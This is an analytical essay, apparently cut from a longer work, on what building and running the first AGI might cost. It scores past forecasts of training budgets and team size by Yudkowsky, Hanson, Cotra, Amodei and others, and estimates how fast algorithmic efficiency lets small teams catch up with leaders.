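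*Counting AGIs* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who supposed that letting a model make good use of ten times as many tokens at inference would improve it roughly as much as ten times the training compute. Training the invented model on ten times as much text adds 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP once, while lengthening a 1,000-token answer to 10,000 tokens adds 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP every time. The longer training run uses less compute overall only after 60 billion answers. If Aschenbrenner is right, a company with a vast number of customers has good reason to train more, while a laboratory that wants to reach a new level of ability just once can do so with far less compute at inference. The first system to count as AGI could therefore be unusually expensive to run.

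The philosopher Toby Ord examined this possibility in his 2025 paper *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He argued that if the first human-level systems need enormous amounts of inference, they may cost more per hour than people do, and few copies will run at first. This weakens Karnofsky's argument. It also makes published or stolen weights less important, because whoever has them still needs the computing power to use them well, and it undermines laws based on a model's training compute.

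Ord also described how copies could become cheap to run again. A developer could pay for slow, careful reasoning inside the laboratory and train the next model to give the same answers quickly. The expensive inference would then be part of the cost of training, and users would get a cheaper model. Later that year, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he argued that most of the gains from reinforcement learning had come from teaching models to use longer chains of thought, which users pay for with every answer.

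Agents have considerably increased the amount of inference. Tom's Hardware reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. The agents' total overstates the work involved, because more than 85% of their tokens came from text already in a cache. Rereading cached text costs much less than processing it the first time, but the cache still takes up scarce memory. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX*, an analysis for the hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, that agents with long contexts now dominate commercial inference.

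In May, Epoch estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people and companies used was growing about tenfold. It therefore expected the largest models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Some employers already accept high prices. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, or about $75,000 in a working year, which is nearly sixty times the cost of the Kimi copy that generates text nonstop.

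Running a large population of agents would also be expensive. If a fifth of the compute in Li and Bye's estimate served paying customers at current prices, those customers would spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But according to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The owner of the first AGI may therefore have to choose between running a few copies immediately and waiting a year or two to run many.

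## How the forecasts of cost and scale came out

Some of the forecasts name a year that has passed. Others are about the first AGI and can't be settled while people disagree about whether one exists. A fair assessment has to score the two kinds separately.

### Rules for scoring

Plans and forecasts should be judged differently. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it". He did not carry out the plan, but that does not make his 2010 deadline a false prediction. The plan's factual assumptions, such as the price of renting a supercomputer, do count as forecasts, as does the date his institute gave for superhuman AI.

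Until people agree that an AGI exists, the record of today's companies can only make a claim about the first one look more or less likely. A claim about the largest training run of 2024 already has an answer, even if outsiders have to estimate it.

Forecasts about hardware, money, people, secrecy and the number of contenders need to be scored separately, because a writer can be right about one and wrong or silent about another.

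Cost forecasts also need some tolerance, because the true costs are uncertain. Cottier and colleagues think their estimates for individual models are accurate to within a factor of three or four, or a factor of five for models trained on Google's chips. It seems fair to accept a forecast within a factor of three of the best estimate, provided both are for the same kind of cost.

### The early expectations

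| Subject | Author and year | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030 | Prices fell faster | Held |
| Hardware | Yudkowsky, 2008 | A desktop computer could probably run a humanlike mind | Nobody has written such a program | Open |
| Money | Good, 1966 | The first ultraintelligent machine would be very expensive | The closest companies spend billions of dollars a year | Open, looks right |
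| Money | Yudkowsky, 2000 | A couple of million dollars would rent the hardware for the final run | The costliest known training run cost about $400 million | Open, looks wrong |
| People | Yudkowsky, 2000 | No single project with realistic funding could build a mind | The leading companies employ thousands and draw on a worldwide industry | Open, looks right |
| People | Yudkowsky, note of 2000–2001 | A private research team could design the seed AI | No small team is known to be near the frontier | Open, looks wrong |
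| Secrecy | Yudkowsky, 2000 | The final run could take place quietly | Developers advertise their models but publish little about training them | Open |
| Contenders | Yudkowsky, 2008 | One project could leave the rest of the world far behind | Several companies have comparable models | Open, looks wrong |
| Contenders | Hanson, 2008 | Projects would converge on common designs and share improvements | Most leading developers use the transformer | Held |
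| Date | Singularity Institute, 2001 | Superhuman AI would probably arrive around 2008 or 2010 | It did not | Failed |

Yudkowsky's forecast of a couple of million dollars looked reasonable for about twenty years. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run up to 2017 was that of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, at $600,000. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) would have cost $1.65 million on Google's chips at full speed, but thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the truth. The most expensive known run has now cost about two hundred times Yudkowsky's figure. The comparison is loose, because his figure assumed a program that could already redesign itself, and no company has had one.

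Yudkowsky's estimate of the staff needed shrank over time. His plan of 2000 called for a whole industry, but around 2005 he was recruiting for a much smaller effort. On a recruiting page that the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Yudkowsky told applicants that a better theory of AI might let the project get by with fewer people, but that "those few people will have to be brilliant". The earlier view has proved more accurate, partly because the leading companies found funding that would have seemed unrealistic in 2000. The top level of funding in his plan was roughly $1 billion, an amount Anthropic spent on compute about every nine days in the third quarter of 2026.

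The claim about desktop computers is the hardest to judge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate written some fifteen years later, quotes Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a 2008 desktop could run a mind about as smart as a human's, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Because the estimate is about what is possible, heavy spending on data centers can't refute it, though someone could confirm it by writing such a program.

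### Training budgets since 2018

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Ryan Carey and Garfinkel both argued that this growth could not last. As *On AI and Compute* summarizes their views, Carey expected it to pass some interesting milestones first, while Garfinkel was more pessimistic. Garfinkel reasoned that if so much progress in AI had come from rapidly growing compute, that progress would have to slow too.

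Lohn and Musser priced the trend using Google's rental rate of about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the work that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day. On that trend, the largest run would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory, and by May 2023 it would have cost $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson. By June 2026 it would have cost more than US GDP. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, this would have been delayed only until May 2027.

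*AI and Compute* concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and well before 2026. It also calculated that, by the end of 2025, the trend would require using every GPU in every data center for three years to train one model.

The trend did break. Their figures imply about 20 million petaFLOPS-days for a model released in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. If GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Davidson assumed, it used about 350,000 petaFLOPS-days, nearly sixty times less. The trend may never have been that steep, since Epoch AI put the doubling time since the start of deep learning at six months, or fourfold growth a year.

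Lohn and Musser's inferences from the coming break have held up less well. They expected compute to grow more slowly and researchers to turn toward better algorithms and more specialized systems. They advised governments to invest in talented people rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. The leading developers improved their algorithms, but they also increased their compute spending three- or fourfold a year. Growth slowed long before anyone reached the sums that Lohn and Musser thought improbable. The most expensive known training run still cost only about a ninth as much as the National Ignition Facility, so nobody yet knows how much a developer would pay for a run.

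Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which Karnofsky later used, assumed that a developer would be willing to spend about $1 billion on a training run by 2025, and that this sum would then double every two years. Interpolating smoothly between the cost of GPT-4 and the record of July 2026 gives an estimate for the costliest run at the end of 2025 of about $270 million amortized, or roughly $600 million at rental rates in 2026 dollars. Her figure was somewhat high but within tolerance on the rental basis. Costs have been growing faster than she assumed and could exceed her projection in 2027.

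Budgets were only one part of Cotra's model. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay about AI timelines, Kokotajlo reported that she gave a 50% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. At $2.50 per chip-hour and the utilization assumed earlier for the hypothetical laboratory, that much computation would cost over $200 quadrillion. Her dates therefore depended far more on cheaper hardware and better algorithms than on whether a company would spend $1 billion or $3 billion.

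Amodei's 2024 forecast came from inside the industry but was less accurate. The same smooth line gives a cost of about $300 million at rental rates for the end of that year, so his figure of close to $1 billion was probably too high by a factor of three, though Google and others may have spent more than outsiders know. According to Cottier and colleagues, he also expected costs of up to $10 billion within the next two years, which was much further off. Anthropic's whole compute bill for the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, was less than $10 billion.

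Amodei's $10 billion figure was for training runs. Read as the price of a cluster, it was, if anything, too low for 2026, when a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion, but almost any forecast of AI spending comes true if readers can decide afterwards which costs to count.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run in 2027 would cost over $1 billion if their trend continued. From $400 million in July 2026, the record cost would pass $1 billion around August 2027 at their growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, or around November if it only doubles each year. Some run may already have cost over $1 billion, since it would be enough for the $400 million figure to be too low by a factor of three.

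In a 2024 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took nearly the opposite view to Lohn and Musser's. It expected private companies could pay, without government help, for models with about a million times GPT-4's effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms. This forecast will take years to test. CNAS also warned that rising costs might leave an oligopoly at the frontier, which fairly describes the frontier in 2026.

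### Would AGI cost too much to matter?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), a biologist who worked on AI for drug development and a physicist at OpenAI, made the most detailed argument based on cost. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean systems already in use on a large scale, and they excluded a brilliant machine that cost $1,000 an hour.

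They split the question into ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The forecast multiplies ten probabilities to get 0.4%. The first five are the chances of finding the right algorithms, finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, getting running costs below $25 an hour, building cheap and capable robots, and massively scaling up chips and power. The last five are the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, wars, pandemics and depressions.

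The 46% estimate for chips and power mostly reflects uncertainty about how much hardware AGI needs. Manufacturing 100,000 silicon wafers would be easy, while the investment needed for a billion would be nearly impossible. The estimate also assumes that people already see AGI coming and are building chip factories and power plants much faster than in 2023. Without that assumption, it would have been substantially lower.

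They gave cheap inference only a 16% chance. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a million times Moravec's figures, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times that. They judged current hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected at most a hundredfold improvement in fifteen years. If Moravec's estimate is right, cheap enough hardware is already on sale, so much of the disagreement about cost is about how much computing a brain does.

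The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Capital spending by the four largest data center builders has roughly tripled in two years. A copy of Kimi K2.6 that writes nonstop costs about 15 cents an hour in output tokens, so it could write 170 times as much and still cost about $25 an hour. But Kimi cannot do nearly all human work, and GPT-6 Astra, which comes closer, cost far more than human players on the ARC puzzles. The deadline is 2043, and even then a single outcome will be little evidence of whether 46% or 16% was the right number.

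Expense is only part of their case. If cheap inference and the scale-up were both certain, the product would rise from 0.4% to about 5.4%. They admit that a method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they defend it by saying that they chose steps general enough to cover every plausible route and made each probability properly conditional. A reader who accepts all ten steps can still doubt the numbers, since slight pessimism in each estimate would compound into a very low product.

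| Author and year | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A developer would be willing to spend $1 billion on a run by 2025 | About $600 million at rental rates | Held, a little high |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Compute would stop doubling every 3.4 months well before 2026 | GPT-4 fell nearly sixtyfold short of the trend | Held |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Progress would rely less on adding compute | Developers' compute spending kept growing three- or fourfold a year | Failed so far |
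| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 46% chance of a massive scale-up of chips and power by 2043, if earlier steps succeed | Capital spending has tripled in two years | Open |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 16% chance of AGI for under $25 an hour by 2043, if earlier steps succeed | Cheap models exist but cannot do all human work | Open |
| Amodei, 2024 | Close to $1 billion for one run in 2024 | About $300 million at rental rates | Probably failed |
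| Amodei, 2024 | Up to $10 billion for one run within two years | Nearly $900 million at rental rates | Failed |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Over $1 billion for the largest run in 2027, if the trend continues | About $400 million amortized by July 2026 | Open, on course |
| CNAS, 2024 | Rising costs might leave an oligopoly at the frontier | A handful of companies lead | Held so far |

### If today's systems are not AGI

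One simple defense of the small-team forecast is that nobody has built AGI yet. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that neural networks had produced impressive commercial products but no progress toward AGI, so Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss them. Garfinkel accepted part of this reasoning. He listed the failed forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive among the fairly clear misses, but he put the forecast that a small team with little computing power would build AGI among the disputable cases, calling it "very likely to resolve negatively".

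The defense works only on definitions of AGI that no system has yet met. If AGI arrived with the large language models of 2023, as Agüera y Arcas argues, or with Astra, as Brockman suggested, it came from a large and expensive project, and the forecast was wrong.

Yudkowsky himself no longer expects the first AGI to be built cheaply, though he still thinks cleverer researchers could do it. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which the review quotes, he said that if AGI came soon, it was reasonable to guess that people would still get their results by spending huge amounts on compute. He attributed this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science".

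Settling the matter would take a test of AGI that both sides accept before anyone passes it. After that, several observations would count:

- If a company that has spent billions on development passes first, the small-team forecast fails on money and people.
- If a few dozen people pass first on a total budget of several million dollars, it holds.
- If they pass by improving an open-weight model, somebody else has paid for most of the training. Bostrom's prediction of a small final team that builds on public work would then hold, but the low estimate of the total cost would not.
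- If a small team finds a cheap method only after a large company has succeeded, the forecast about the first project fails, while Yudkowsky's claim about insight turns out to be right.
- If outsiders learn of the system only after it works, the prediction of a quiet final run holds, whoever built it.
- The time until a second developer passes would show whether one project can really leave the others behind.

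### Hindsight and selective quotation

The track record of anyone who has written about AI for twenty years depends heavily on which statements are selected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* limits this problem by scoring a single collection, some 700 pages of debate and follow-up from 2008 to 2013. The reviewer mostly kept predictions that the text repeats, gave page numbers, and asked whose view would have left a believer more surprised by the following fifteen years. Hanson did slightly better overall. He did better on the importance of compute and on whether projects would share improvements, while Yudkowsky did better on Cyc.

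Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The reviewer thought this described AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom. Its main techniques already existed, but running them on graphics chips let its creators train a much larger network in a week. The reviewer conceded that Hanson wrote less about compute than Yudkowsky did. One commenter argued that Hanson's emphasis on engineering many separate skills implied that deep learning could not work at all. Hanson seems to have been right that hardware would matter, but not to have foreseen what people would do with it.

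Another commenter suggested that researchers in 2008 might have got far on their own hardware if someone had sent them the paper that introduced the transformer, but might still have needed years to invent the right methods if they had been sent today's chips instead. The commenter added that if Hanson were right, whoever could spend the most on chips would have the best models, whereas any technology company with the right researchers could usually raise enough money. Events since then support both views. OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of companies that own far more hardware, but they have had to rent that hardware for tens of billions of dollars a year.

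Even on sharing, whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right depends on what counts as sharing. Hanson was right if it means that people can carry a technique from one project to another. Some commenters sided with Yudkowsky because developers still train most new models from scratch and two separately trained language models cannot easily exchange what they have learned.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples to show overconfidence and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He noted that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made one of the worst predictions. Garfinkel also estimated a 50% chance that he would need to correct something. His own 2018 warning that AI could not keep up its pace would look bad on a similar list.

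In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano relies on just two of Yudkowsky's predictions to question his understanding of how research works. One was that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, and the other was that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano calls only the Higgs prediction incorrect.

A sympathetic reviewer could select the opposite quotations. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that a mind would be a huge project, and in the debate volume that he couldn't rule out a large agency running its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. Both quotations are accurate. But in the same passage of the debate volume he said he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", so a reviewer who leaves that out presents the exception as his forecast.

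## How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

A capability that only a large company can afford today may come within a small team's budget in a few years, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. In 2017, training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, as Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Forecasts that a small team would build AGI could therefore still come true for a later AGI, though they look wrong for the first. The delay depends on how fast the cost falls, and the best-known estimates range from a factor of about 3 a year to a factor of 60.

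### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a training recipe needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If one recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a later one needs 10²³, the later recipe is ten times as efficient. A recipe includes the training data, so some of the gains that researchers call algorithmic come from better text.

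In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an equation to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining.

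Most tests are useful for only a year or two, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

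This figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The team left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because their training compute doesn't include the compute used for the stronger model.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took a series of capability levels and, for each, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope for 2023 to 2025 was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and an average using his subjective weights was 60-fold. For the following year he expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

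### Why the estimates disagree

Scher's period includes the arrival of reasoning models, which the 2024 estimate does not cover. He also tracked the most efficient models, whereas the estimate of 6 is based on the most capable ones. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the best methods, their estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The estimated savings can also depend on which test score is chosen as the target. Early models can reach an easy score with only a little more compute than later ones, so better algorithms seem to have saved little. An early design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard score, which makes nearly all the progress seem to come from algorithms. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raises this problem for image classifiers, but it applies to any test.

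Fitting a line to very few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calculates that, at this pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. Researchers who fit equations to many models avoid this problem, but they usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate. Developers also tune newer models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

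Anson Ho, who led both of the earlier studies and wrote the Epoch article, now guesses that the rate is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) supported the old figure of 3 with a different kind of data. The price of a fixed score from open-weight models has also fallen about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

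### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today. Its price has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before a team with $1 million can afford the same run, which takes

years = ln 1,000 ÷ ln (yearly rate)

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Years, better methods only | Years, with chips also 1.3 times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
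| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The figure of 1.3 comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at a factor of about 1.5 a year, which would shorten the first wait to 4.6 years. Cheaper chips make less difference when methods improve quickly.

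The same formula applies to Yudkowsky's guess that the final run would cost a couple of million dollars. The most expensive run in Epoch's data cost about $400 million. That cost would fall to $2 million in 4.8 years if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, or in 1.3 years if it fell by a factor of 60 each year.

The highest rate, a 60-fold fall in cost each year, is hard to believe for more than a short period. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in 2023. At the highest rate, the final run for an equally good model would cost less than $10 by December 2026. If the cost fell 3-fold each year, that run would cost about $650,000.

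### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more people reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets everyone reach a higher capability on the same budget. They write performance as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, fₕ gives the amount of compute that money buys with the available hardware, and fₐ gives the performance that algorithms achieve with that compute. An improvement in either function reduces the investment needed for a given performance and raises the performance that a given investment buys.

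If a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $10 million using the same methods, the leader uses a hundred times as much compute. In the equation from the Rosetta Stone paper, that difference corresponds to 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units of capability, about three-quarters of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If methods improve sixfold a year, both companies gain 0.30 units a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after 2.6 years, but by then the leader has also gained 0.77 units, so the gap between them is unchanged.

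Leaders also raise their budgets. If the leader's spending follows the 2.4-fold yearly trend for the largest runs and the follower's stays at $10 million, each year's new frontier takes the follower about half a year longer to match than the previous year's (ln 2.4 ÷ ln 6 = 0.49). The follower still reaches any fixed level of capability eventually.

This example assumes that everyone learns of new methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute developers need for the same capability varies by a factor of up to 61. An outsider may therefore have to wait much longer than the average rate implies.

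### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models are a rough test of this theory, because their developers mostly have smaller budgets than the leaders. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the lag at three months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

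The lag looks longer on some other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though outside companies that host open models may degrade them and make the private results look worse.

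Open models can also match a closed model's score within months and still be far behind the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index where the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. But users may not need the extra nine points. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

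Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5 and came within two points of it on Epoch's index. General progress in methods probably can't explain so short a lag on its own. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as much. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 6-fold a year, it would have fallen only 2.3-fold in that time, and even at 60-fold a year, only sevenfold. Either the compute estimates are wrong or Moonshot had other advantages, such as unusually good methods or training data from stronger models.

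The companies behind these models are large, though small compared with OpenAI. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spent over $200 million on research compute in a year, so its four-month lag is little evidence of how long a team with $1 million would need to train an equally good model. Such a team can, however, download Z.ai's weights and build on them.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

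The yearly rates may also be wrong for anyone who trains small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed.

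Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain in efficiency of 21.7 times, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that most language researchers used before the transformer. Including published estimates for improvements that the experiments did not cover, such as better data, still gave a total of less than 100 times.

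Gundlach's team found most of the missing gain in the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending both curves to the budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the move to transformers and the better balance of model size and text that Hoffmann's group found in 2022.

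These results matter for the access effect because an invention of this kind mostly helps people who can afford a large run. Nobody trained an LSTM on the scale of a 2023 model, so the 3,360-fold saving is measured against a hypothetical cost. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a scale that small laboratories can afford, Gundlach and colleagues put a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

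The cost of reproducing GPT-2 has also fallen. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that the company's 2019 training run would have cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time. In January 2026 he spent about $73 to train a model that did as well on a set of standard tests. That is a nearly 600-fold drop in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Part of the drop came from cheaper chips. If compute per dollar improved 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, better methods contributed only 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year.

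Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a similar rate in a controlled experiment. They paired public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and used each pair to train small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better methods and data together reduced the compute needed for the same performance 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, without cheaper chips, the cost of a capability would take fifteen years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million.

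Better data contributed a factor of 12 over the whole period in this experiment, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes. This is encouraging for small teams, because they can download the same text collections and small models benefit most from careful data selection. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to show many of the gains that matter at the frontier. They also tested the models on fairly easy questions.

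There are good reasons to doubt that scale explains everything. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach's team extrapolated the curves across about five orders of magnitude, and that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, researchers with a fixed budget might have found more methods that work well at that budget.

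### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

In January 2025, many people took the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small budget was enough. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published a few weeks earlier, gave a training cost of $5.576 million. The company had used 2.788 million chip-hours and valued each at a rental price of $2. Pretraining took nearly all of those hours, while teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 and the later stages took 5,000.

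The number is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to run at about a third of its peak speed, which is normal for a well-run training job.

DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would cost about $80 million at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier for the invented laboratory. If final runs made up the same share of research compute as at MiniMax or Z.ai, DeepSeek's research would have used $25 million to $45 million of compute in total. The figure also predates R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. In 2025 the company reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, again counting only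 chip rental.

V3 was also less of a break with the trend than it seemed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times as much as V3. V3 came out 21 months later. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sevenfold by then. V3 was the better model, so DeepSeek beat that rate, but a rate of 6 or 10 times a year would account for the difference. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year, a figure that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists alongside two estimates near 3.

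### How much of the leaders' work a follower can skip

A follower can save compute by distillation. It sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's answers are cleaner and more relevant than most text on the internet, so the follower's model learns from them quickly. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

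The 3% does not include the cost of training BERT, which had to be done first. Distillation makes it cheaper to approach the stronger model's performance but does not by itself provide a way to surpass it. A company that relied on distillation alone would always need a stronger model to distill, so the method does little for a team that wants to build the first AGI.

Published research also saves followers the cost of finding out which ideas work at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A leader has to pay for large experiments to tell which ones will fail, but a follower can skip those failures if the leader publishes what it learned or an employee takes that knowledge to another company.

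MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, so they seem to have skipped much of the research. But most of their spending still went to work other than final training runs, so knowing that a method works is evidently not enough to get it working on one's own data and machines.

### Is yesterday's frontier enough?

Some tasks require only a fixed level of ability. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest company can hardly do better than a student. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. Leaders near a ceiling gain little from better methods, and everyone else catches up. In financial trading, by contrast, a firm profits by being faster or more accurate than its rivals, so last year's best model may be nearly worthless.

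Most people define AGI by human ability, which doesn't rise from year to year as AI's does, so the standard is fixed. If the language models of 2023 met it, as Agüera y Arcas argues, small teams can nearly afford to train an AGI. If a company meets a stricter definition in 2027 with a billion-dollar training run, the rates in the table imply that a team with $1 million and the recipe could repeat the run between late 2028 and 2033.

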